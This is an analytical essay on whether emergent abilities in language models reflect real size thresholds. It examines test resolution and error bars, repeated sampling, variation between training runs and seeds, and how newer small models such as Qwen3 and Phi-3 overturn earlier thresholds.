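On a multiple-choice test, researchers have to distinguish a weak capability from lucky guessing. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's true accuracy and n is the number of questions. For a model guessing among four options on 32 questions, that is 7.7 percentage points. Such a model gets eight right on average, but it gets 12 or more right about 8% of the time and 13 or more about 4% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, researchers can rule out guessing only if a model gets at least 13 right, or 41%. A model with a true accuracy of 35% would score lower than that about two times in three.

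For small differences, the required number of questions grows quickly. To distinguish a true accuracy p₁ from the chance level p₀, one needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits the risk of mistaking a guesser for a capable model to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a model that really has accuracy p₁. Distinguishing 28% accuracy from 25% takes about 1,300 questions, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

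### The short tests of 2022

BIG-Bench's logical-arguments task has 32 questions. Wei, Tay and colleagues list it among the tasks that emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, although they warn that the small number of questions may add noise. A high enough score on a test this short can still show that a large model succeeded, but the test can't show that the smaller models lacked the capability. A model that got eight of the 32 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 13% to 42%.

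Wei, Tay and colleagues left 40 of BIG-Bench's 210 tasks unclassified, three of them (known unknowns, suicide risk and "what is the tao") because they had too few questions. On most of the other 37, models beat chance but did not improve with size. The researchers give no minimum number of questions, so it isn't clear why 32 was enough for the logical arguments task.

The chain-of-thought experiment used tests of very different lengths. SayCan, which tests how well a model chooses a robot's actions, has 120 questions, AQuA has 254, and GSM8K has 1,319. The next table gives the standard error for some of the changes that Wei, Wang and colleagues reported. The calculation treats the scores under the two prompts as independent, but both prompts used the same questions, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller.

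| Test | Model | Standard | Chain of thought | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | LaMDA 8B | 28.3 | 33.3 | +5.0 | 6.0 |
| SayCan | PaLM 8B | 34.2 | 40.0 | +5.8 | 6.2 |
| SayCan | UL2 20B | 20.0 | 41.7 | +21.7 | 5.8 |
| AQuA | LaMDA 137B | 25.5 | 20.6 | −4.9 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 | 1.5 |

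A change smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. LaMDA 8B's gain on SayCan comes from six questions and PaLM 8B's from seven, so neither is good evidence that written steps help small models. UL2's gain is nearly four standard errors, so it remains an exception to the 100-billion rule. LaMDA 137B's loss on AQuA, which looked like an exception in the other direction, may also be due to chance.

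The GSM8K evidence is stronger. PaLM 8B's small loss with written steps could be chance, but a true gain of more than about one point is unlikely, and PaLM 62B gained 20 points. The interval of 8 to 62 billion parameters for PaLM therefore doesn't depend on which questions happened to be in the test.

### Adding questions to the arithmetic tests

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by keeping exact match as the metric and generating more questions for their multiplication and addition tasks. If the small models had scored zero because the original tests had too few questions to detect rare successes, some successes should appear in the larger tests.

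Every GPT-3 model tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, scored above chance on both tasks. So even by the strict rule, the smallest models had some ability.

However, scoring above chance is weak evidence that a model can add. The sum of two four-digit numbers can take about 18,000 values, so a random guess would be right about 0.006% of the time. A model whose answers are roughly the right size and end in the correct digit will do much better than that, even if it can't add.

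The result still shows a weakness in Wei's definition of emergence, because with enough questions researchers will often find some trace of an ability in smaller models. A claim that a capability is absent needs a margin, such as "below 1%", and enough questions to establish it.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

A program can generate endless addition problems, but for most tasks people have to write the questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead ask the model the same question many times. Their method, PassUntil, has four steps:

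1. The model writes an answer, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. A program checks the answer. If it is wrong, the model tries again.
3. The attempts stop after r correct answers, with r as low as 1 or 2. The total number of attempts is K.
4. The question's score is r/K, and the test score is the average over all questions.

A model with a 0.18% success rate needs 556 attempts on average to get its first correct answer. Hu and colleagues usually allowed up to 100,000 attempts per question, enough to measure success rates of around 0.001%. The method would not work with greedy decoding, which Wei, Wang and colleagues used, because the model would give the same answer every time.

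The score r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. It is too high on average when r is small, because an early lucky success raises it so much. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.18%, the average score over many questions would be about 1.1%. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias but requires at least two successes. The bias may not affect all of the published results, because the scores Hu and colleagues print for two programming problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests a fixed number of attempts.

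Extra attempts also make a correct answer by luck more likely. In one task, Emoji Movie, the model has to name the film that a row of emojis describes, and an answer passes if it contains the title. Some titles are common words, such as "It", which small models produced by accident about as often as large ones. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 questions for this reason. They didn't apply the method to multiple-choice tests, where guessing would succeed within a few attempts, so it can't be used to check the thresholds reported on MMLU.

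### What repeated sampling found

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. On one hard programming problem, the three smallest models never succeeded. The 500-million-parameter model solved it in 0.06% of attempts, the 900-million model in 0.19% and the 1.5-billion model in 0.81%. If each of these six models had been allowed only one attempt, all of them would almost certainly have scored zero.

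They then tried to predict the largest model's scores from the smaller ones. For this they used the exact-match formula from the scoring check, with the answer length absorbed into the constant c:

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Here N is again the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants fitted to the data. The researchers fitted each question separately, partly using the loss on the correct answers, and predicted that the 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve 5.987% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The actual figure was 5.990%.

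That was their best result. The same method overestimated the score on Emoji Movie by 19%, and fitting a single curve to all of HumanEval gave errors of 9% and 21% for the two series. The predictions also extended only from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters, a factor of 1.6. Predicting GPT-3 175B from GPT-3 13B would mean extending the curve by a factor of 13.

Some curves did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting a date in an odd format. On five of them, success rates rose smoothly but faster with size than the formula allows, which they call "accelerated emergence". On two others, the models with 30 and 100 million parameters never succeeded on any question in 100,000 attempts at each.

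These results don't match the 2022 classification by Wei, Tay and colleagues, which listed Emoji Movie as emergent and this group of pattern tasks as smoothly improving. With finer measurement of much smaller models, performance on Emoji Movie followed the ordinary formula, while performance on most of the pattern tasks accelerated. A jump on a coarse test therefore doesn't reliably show whether the underlying success rate is speeding up.

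The acceleration also counts against a common explanation of emergence, that the model must get every step of a multi-step task right. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula independently, the combined success rate improves no faster than the formula predicts. The easy steps improve first, and the slowest step then limits the combined rate.

Hu and colleagues propose instead that a model contains several circuits (internal mechanisms) that can solve the same task. Progress speeds up when a circuit that improves quickly with size overtakes one that improves slowly. A formula with two circuits fitted the curves better, but we would expect that, because it has four adjustable constants instead of two and there were only seven model sizes. They call their test of this idea "superficial".

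The evidence for acceleration is limited because each pattern task had only 20 questions and the curves don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. None of the models had close to 100 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether success rates accelerate at that size.

### What an evaluation should report

More attempts per question can't make up for having few questions. If a test has n questions, chosen at random, and the model answers each one K times, then

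variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. Suppose a model solves half the questions of some kind 40% of the time and never solves the other half, so its average is 20%. On 20 questions, the standard error is 8.9 points with one attempt each and 5.1 with ten. Even with unlimited attempts, it only falls to 4.5, because another 20 questions might have been easier or harder. An evaluation should therefore report the number of questions and the number of attempts at each, along with how the model chose its tokens.

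It should also give an interval for every score and explain what the interval covers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes statistical methods for doing this, and *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist for authors with an item for naming the source of variation behind each error bar. The error bars that Wei, Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 cover only variation from the order of the examples in the prompt. LaMDA 137B's score of 14.3% on GSM8K had an error bar of ±0.4 points, while the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.0 point.

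The checklist also warns against symmetric error bars that extend outside the possible range. This matters most for the small models in a claim about emergence, because their scores are close to zero. For one success in 32 questions, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from −3% to 9%, while a Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 0.6% to 16%. For no successes, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model would never succeed. The rule of three gives a more useful statement, such as "0 of 1,000 questions correct, one attempt each, true rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence".

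## Check whether a second training run gives the same threshold

More test questions give a more precise score for one trained model, but they don't show how much the score would vary between training runs. The random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the training text. If a second run with a different seed learned a task that the first did not, the threshold would move even though the model size, data and scoring rule stayed the same.

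Scaling curves rarely show how much results vary between training runs, because each point usually comes from a single run. The main reason is cost, which *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) cites for its own experiments. To estimate the variation, the researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model 90% of the way through training and finished it three times on different text. The average score over ten tests had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. But the three models shared most of their training, so the comparison can't show whether training again from scratch would have produced different capabilities.

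Even if you use the same seed at every size, each point on the curve is still a separate random draw. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* points out that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

### What luck can do to a threshold

Suppose chance partly determines whether a training run learns a task, and larger models are more likely to learn it. Runs that learn the task score 80%, and the others score zero. A developer trains one model at each size.

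| Parameters | Chance that a run learns the task | Chance that the series first succeeds here | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 40 billion | 40% | 36% | 32% |
| 100 billion | 80% | 43% | 64% |

The developer is most likely to report a threshold of 100 billion parameters. This happens when the first two models fail and the third succeeds, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 43%. The developer would see scores of 0%, 0% and 80% and might conclude that the task needs 100 billion parameters, although one run in ten learns it with 10 billion. In 11% of cases, no model in the series succeeds.

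Two developers who followed the same recipe would get the same result only about a third of the time. Luck could therefore explain some of the disagreement between model families in 2022, along with differences in data and model sizes. About 14% of series would contain a model that fails where a smaller one succeeds.

Successes at 10 billion parameters are rare enough that a developer would need to train 29 models of that size to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one learn the task.

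### Hundreds of runs of the same small model

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measured these odds directly on models small enough to train hundreds of times. The models were transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, and each head computes how much weight a token should give to every earlier token. The researchers varied the numbers of layers and heads separately.

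One task was addition, with the digits of the answer in reverse order and markers to show each digit's position. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers, which tests whether they had learned a method that works on longer problems. The other task was counting from one number to another, with sequences of up to 30 in training and 60 in the test. The researchers trained 200 models of each size for addition and 250 for counting.

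At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with some runs handling the longer problems well, others hardly at all, and few in between. The researchers then drew scaling curves the usual way, with one run per size, using the same seed number throughout each curve. On the counting task, seed 93 gave a flat line followed by a jump, while seed 205 gave a fairly steady rise. These were the most extreme of the 250 seeds, but a developer could have published either one as the only curve.

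For addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average over all runs rose more gradually. The average rose because more runs got past 20% accuracy and those that did became more accurate. Both changes were gradual, except between two and three layers.

To check whether exact match had created the two groups, the researchers took the highest token loss in each correct answer and averaged these losses over the test. This measure varies smoothly but, like exact match, depends on the worst token in each answer. The addition models still fell into two groups, but the split was less clear for counting, where the failed runs spread over a wide range of losses.

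On the counting task, there was also a range of sizes in which adding heads lowered the average score. The average kept rising among runs that scored at least 50%, but fewer runs reached that score, which pulled the overall average down. A dip in a published scaling curve could have the same cause.

### The smallest size that can succeed

The smallest models failed in every run. In the addition experiment, models with eight heads per layer needed at least three layers for any run to succeed, and models with six layers needed at least two heads per layer. The researchers call these sizes the minimum capacity for the task. Models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have reported a threshold well above the minimum.

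The minimum is an estimate because, by the rule of three, 200 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%. The three-layer figure is also a little uncertain, because an appendix lists two-layer models among those with the clearest split on addition.

The threshold isn't a parameter count either. A transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, excluding those that represent its vocabulary, and each head in these models adds 64 to the width. The six-layer models with two heads therefore had about 1.2 million parameters, and some of them learned to add longer numbers. None of the one-layer models with eight heads did, even though they were larger, with about 3.1 million parameters.

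### Retraining part of a language model

Researchers had seen similar splits in real language models before. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied the starting weights and the data order when training existing models further on specific tasks. On two small datasets, the scores formed two groups, one of which was close to the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

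*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* tested whether this happens with MMLU, one of the best-known cases of emergence, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training these from scratch many times would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on a mix of news articles and MMLU questions. They report doing this 80 times for each mix, although an appendix gives 20 for the mixes used with the larger model.

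With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the chance level. With more than 20%, all of them scored around chance or better, as the 1.5-billion-parameter models already did at 10%.

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. If the true distribution had only one peak, a departure at least this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The loss on the training data formed a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, though, so the models differed on MMLU but not much in general.

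This experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge than its use of MMLU suggests. A model that scores near zero on four-option questions isn't giving valid answers, so the lower group hadn't learned the multiple-choice format. The models had also learned most of what they knew before the researchers randomised the top of the network. The two sets of models differed in training as well as size, because the larger ones went through the data five times and the smaller ones twice.

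A third experiment avoided these problems by training models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted either of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one, and the test used sentences where only the second rule works. For example, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. A developer who trained one model at each size could have concluded either that the extra layers create the ability or that they destroy it.

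### How a capability can appear suddenly during training

These experiments show that runs differ, but not what the successful ones learned. Some evidence on that comes from Pythia, a family of open models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs with new seeds for each of the five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Including the original, each size has ten complete runs, with 154 copies of the model saved during each run.

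In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when each of these copies first solved a task. In one task, the model was given a string, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. All ten runs learned this at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. The moment of success varied widely between seeds and came earlier on average in larger models.

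Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the jump. But for most of training, the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a rise that took a billion tokens would look instantaneous.

Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the models had suddenly learned where to direct their attention. They tested this by patching, which means copying part of one network's activity into another:

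1. Take the first saved copy that solves the task and the copy just before it.
2. Run the later copy on the test text and record the attention pattern of every head, meaning the weights it gives to earlier tokens.
3. Run the earlier copy on the same text, replace one head's pattern with the recorded one, and measure how much the probability of the correct token rises. Repeat this for every head.
4. Replace the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects, all at once.

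With the new patterns in place, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one could, so it had already learned nearly everything else the task required. On the repetition task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. A model with only one of them shows little sign of progress in its answers.

The patching results come from single examples, and the researchers selected the 16 heads using the same example on which they measured success. They partly checked for this by comparing the heads that mattered for different examples of the repetition task. In seven of the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads overlapped by 23% on average, well above the roughly 5% for randomly chosen heads, but most of the selected heads still differed between examples.

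Artificial tasks gave a cleaner test because the researchers knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, the model had to predict each of 16 bits from a fixed subset of 16 earlier bits. When each subset contained eight bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 when the researchers nudged its attention toward the correct bits. Models with more heads also learned better, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately.

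If that is right, it could explain why larger models are more likely to succeed. Suppose each head independently has a 1% chance of learning the pattern during training. A model with H heads would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.99^H, which is 22% for 25 heads, 63% for 100 and 98% for 400. The probability rises smoothly with the number of heads, even though each run either learns the pattern or doesn't. This is a simplified illustration, since real heads are not independent and a task may need several of them.

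The timing may also be predictable during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it. Induction relies on an attention head that attends to the previous token. Across runs, the time when this head formed closely tracked the time when induction appeared (a rank correlation of 0.977). The head typically formed 975 steps before induction appeared, a lead of about 15% of training. The method works only for capabilities whose precursors researchers already know, and Howe tested it only on small models.

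### Jumps that stay where they are

Not every sudden change depends on the seed. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharp threshold in how much models memorise that seems to depend more on the training data than on the seed.

They wrote short biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They mixed these with web text and trained Pythia-style models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. For a given share of biographies in the mix, small models remembered almost none of the facts, but above a certain size accuracy quickly rose to more than 60%. Increasing the share of biographies lowered the model size at which this happened. The jumps also appeared in the loss on held-out data, so exact-match scoring did not cause them.

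Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a problem of packing a bag with limited room. Training favours whatever reduces the total loss most for each unit of a model's capacity. For web text, they assume that the loss falls with capacity M as C + A × M^(−α), so the benefit of one more unit is

αA × M^(−(α+1))

This benefit shrinks as the model grows. Storing a biographical fact brings a fixed benefit per unit, which depends on how often the fact appears in the training mix. A small model therefore reduces its loss more by spending all its capacity on web text. Once the model is large enough for the benefit from web text to fall below the benefit from facts, the extra capacity goes to the facts. Setting the two equal gives the threshold:

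M is proportional to (1 / frequency of each fact)^(1/(α+1))

Gu and colleagues measured an α of about 0.283 for their web text. With that value, the formula implies that halving how often a fact appears raises the threshold size by about 72%. They tested the relation by training models on facts of varying frequency. The formula predicted that the lowest frequency at which a model remembered facts would fall in proportion to M^(−1.283), and they measured an exponent of −1.152, which is fairly close.

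Training for longer did not remove the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model had still memorized almost none of them after 512 billion tokens, despite training on each one about 3,000 times. This complicates the finding by Du and colleagues that a small model trained for longer can match a larger one.

Gu and colleagues repeated one series with three seeds, using 70-million-parameter models and varying the share of biographies.

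| Share of biographies | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

The rise began at the same share of biographies each time. This supports a fixed threshold in the data mix, but Gu and colleagues did not repeat the series in which they varied model size. Three seeds are also too few to rule out rare successes. If one run in ten succeeded, there would still be a 73% chance of seeing no successes in three runs. The threshold may have been stable because the score averages over more than a million separate facts, whereas adding longer numbers depends on finding one method.

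Other results suggest that broad measures vary little between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of the same size had similar accuracy on standard tests, except for two 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss had spiked. But the models reached similar scores with different answers, and their agreement on individual questions was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the hardest tests, every model scored no better than guessing, so those tests could not reveal a threshold.

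Even induction, which Howe used to study differences between runs, can look stable across seeds. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with three seeds in each of six configurations and found little variation in when the relevant heads formed. A formula based on batch size and context length predicted the timing well, but it gives the same prediction for all 30 of Howe's runs, so it can't explain the differences between them.

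The effect of a training technique can vary more between runs than the overall score does. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with different seeds averaged between 54.0 and 54.5 on general tests. An extra stage of training on artificial text changed the score on a grammar test by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, depending on the seed. The effect of chain of thought also changes sign at its threshold, from harm to help, so small gains and losses near it could easily differ between runs.

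### What the two sides have to concede

The critics have to accept that some jumps are real. In the addition experiment and in Pythia, individual models went from failing to succeeding on measures with no all-or-nothing step. The case for smooth improvement is stronger for averages over many runs, but a developer trains a single model, not 200, and that model may gain the capability suddenly.

Believers in emergence have to give up the idea that the jump marks the size a task requires. Wei's definition depends on whether an ability is present in smaller models, which is ambiguous when some runs of the same size have it and others don't. In the invented example, the threshold is at most 10 billion parameters if one run has to succeed, and 100 billion if most runs do. A paper that reports a threshold should state which criterion it uses and how many runs support the result.

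Schaeffer's definition, which requires a change to be both sharp and unpredictable, also gives mixed results. A single addition curve can meet both conditions. The memorisation threshold is sharp, but Gu and colleagues can predict how it shifts with model size and data, so it does not meet the second.

### One run per size near 100 billion

All this evidence comes from models far below the disputed size. The largest Pythia models with ten seeds have 410 million parameters, about 1/240 of 100 billion, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated capabilities. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) compared models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their seed. Van der Wal and colleagues report that there were ten, each trained on 210 billion tokens. Training each one took about 9 × 10^21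 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute at which chain-of-thought prompting was said to start working. None of these studies repeated a full training run near 100 billion parameters. The 2022 evidence doesn't include a repeated run at that size either, though someone may have published one elsewhere.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern in the chain-of-thought results, because several model families showed it. On GSM8K, writing out the steps lowered the scores of the three models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters and raised the scores of the five models with 62 to 540 billion. If size made no difference and three of the eight models had failed by chance, the probability that they would be the three smallest would be 1 in 56. However, the models also differed in their training data.

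But three failures are weak evidence of how often a model of about 8 billion parameters would succeed. Even if the three models had been identical, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. The PaLM family, which gave the best interval for the threshold, had only one run at 8 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that gains from chain-of-thought prompting split into two groups as addition scores do, so the true variation between runs could be much smaller than these results allow.

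Training PaLM 8B again several times would have been the most useful check. One run took about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so 29 runs would have taken 1.1 × 10^24, less than half the compute Google used to train PaLM 540B. One run with a clear gain on GSM8K would have shown that 8 billion parameters can be enough. If all 29 had failed, the success rate at that size would probably be below 10%.

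## Check whether smaller models can now do it

One small model that succeeds is enough to refute the claim that a capability needs 100 billion parameters. No number of failures can prove the claim, because a better-trained small model might still succeed. If a model well below a reported threshold has the capability, the threshold depended on the training methods used at the time.

This check takes much less compute than repeating a training run, because developers have already trained the newer models. It is fair only if the newer model does the same task as in the original claim, with equally hard questions and equally strict scoring.

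### Counterexamples from 2022

The survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues already contained counterexamples, including the 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM 62B beat chance but two larger models did not, and the 11-billion-parameter model that learned to follow instructions. The survey also mentions that a short extra stage of pretraining, in which models reconstruct damaged text, produced several BIG-Bench abilities that had been considered emergent. Wei, Tay and colleagues expected more such cases, since researchers who know an ability is possible can look for ways to produce it with less compute.

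They were less sure about MMLU, the 57-subject exam. They thought it might require a model past the threshold, at least if the model was dense and couldn't look things up. Two years later, Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) reported a score of 69% for Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, about a forty-sixth as many as GPT-3. By the usual rule, training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute. This puts Phi-3-mini below the 2022 threshold for MMLU in both parameters and compute, although the compute figure leaves out what was used to generate the synthetic part of its training data.

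### Chain-of-thought reasoning in newer models

The best comparison with the 2022 results on GSM8K uses base models, which have had pretraining but no later tuning for conversation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested several of them using four examples with the steps worked out, compared with the eight that Wei, Wang and colleagues had used.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K with chain of thought |
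|---|---|---|
| GPT (2022) | 175 billion | 46.9 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.9 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 93.4 |
| Qwen3 (mixture of experts) | 235 billion, 22 billion active | 94.4 |

A 27-billion-parameter model now beats PaLM 540B by 24 points. The test has also become too easy to show any effect of size among the best models. Qwen3's largest model has seven times as many parameters as its 32-billion-parameter model but scores only one point higher, which is about one standard error on a test of 1,319 questions.

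For models below 10 billion parameters, harder tests are more informative. AIME is an American competition exam for strong secondary-school students. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing gets almost nothing right. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which introduces versions of Qwen3 that also process images, gives these scores for the 2025 exam, along with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

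| Model | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.9 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 22.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 45.9 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, later release | 47.4 | 69.6 |

GSM8K's word problems are far easier than AIME problems, and LaMDA 8B solved 1.6% of them with chain-of-thought prompting. The later 4-billion-parameter release scored 28 points higher on AIME than the original model of the same size. The exam has only 30 questions, so the standard error of that difference could be as large as 12 points, but a gain this large is still unlikely to be due to chance. Doubling the size from 4 to 8 billion parameters made almost no difference to AIME scores in either series.

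These scores come from models running without their "thinking" mode, in which they write long reasoning in a separate block before they respond. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns thinking off in Qwen3 by putting an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn, and the model responds directly after it. That response can still contain working, so this differs from the standard prompting of 2022, which asked for the answer alone. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that scores rise consistently as the models are allowed more thinking tokens, so written reasoning helps them.

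The scores do not come from a repeat of the 2022 comparison, which tested the same model with and without reasoning steps in the prompt. That comparison is harder to run today, because a model that has learned to write out its steps may do so even when the examples don't show any. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* comes closer and reports a jump in chain-of-thought results at about 1.6 billion parameters, but it used commonsense questions. The newer evidence therefore refutes the broad claim that multi-step reasoning requires around 100 billion parameters, but not the narrower finding that eight worked examples did not help LaMDA 8B or PaLM 8B on GSM8K.

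### Four causes

Developers now train small models on far more text per parameter. Before 2022, they mostly wanted the best model for a given training budget. That changed, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, because running a model for users became a large part of its cost. Developers can then save money overall by training a smaller model for longer than the training budget alone would justify.

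| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM 540B | 0.78 trillion | 1.4 | 25 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 1.34 trillion | 19 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 0.75 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 17 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

Training even the smallest Qwen3 model took more than 10^23 FLOP, the compute at which chain-of-thought prompting reportedly starts to work. The Qwen3 results are therefore evidence against a parameter threshold but are compatible with a compute threshold.

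Developers also choose the text more carefully. The Qwen team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and other properties, then used experiments on small models to decide which individual documents to include. They raised the share of science, code and reasoning in a second stage of pretraining on about 5 trillion tokens. Earlier Qwen models specialised in maths and code wrote some of this text, in the form of textbooks, questions and answers. Microsoft credits Phi-3-mini's results entirely to its training data, a mix of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text.

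Training on such material gives the models practice at the tasks. Wei, Tay and colleagues found emergence surprising partly because pretraining did not explicitly include those tasks. A model trained on many worked solutions has less to learn from eight examples in a prompt.

The third cause is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. In the simplest version, the large model writes solutions and the small one trains on them as ordinary text. In the on-policy version, the small model writes its own solutions, and training moves its probability for each token toward the larger model's, which corrects the mistakes the small model makes. Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters were trained to reason using both methods, with larger models of 32 and 235 billion parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that distillation worked significantly better than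 reinforcement learning and took less compute.

Distillation does not always work this well. Xiao, Cai and colleagues compared several base models with the larger models they were made from, either by distillation or by pruning, which removes parts of a network. Only one of the smaller models, Gemma-2-9B, performed better for its size than the larger model it came from. The researchers suspect that the others had too little training after compression.

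The fourth cause is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the model more likely to write the solutions that passed. This can only work if the model occasionally succeeds, but a capability too weak to show up on most tests may be strong enough to train.

The Qwen team applied this method directly to QwQ-32B. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) relays the team's claim that the model performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion total parameters. Qwen3's models below 10 billion parameters got most of the benefit by imitating larger models that had been through reinforcement learning. Developers usually change all four things at once, so you can't tell from their published scores how much each one contributed.

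### How fast the required size falls

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly smaller models catch up. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would need to get the same score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

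To estimate effective sizes, the researchers trained six small models, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to their loss on test answers, including the reasoning steps. They then used larger models to relate this loss to scores, because most of the small models scored at chance. An effective size of 12 billion parameters is therefore an extrapolation, since it is 15 times the size of the largest model used to fit the loss curve.

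Among 29 open base models, the highest density rose from below 0.1 in February 2023 to about 3 in 2024. The fitted trend was

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

with t in days and A about 0.0073. The density doubles every ln 2 / A = 95 days, so the size needed for a given score halves in the same time. The paper rounds this to 3.3 months elsewhere. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, a later analysis of 51 models released up to April 2025 gave 3.5 months.

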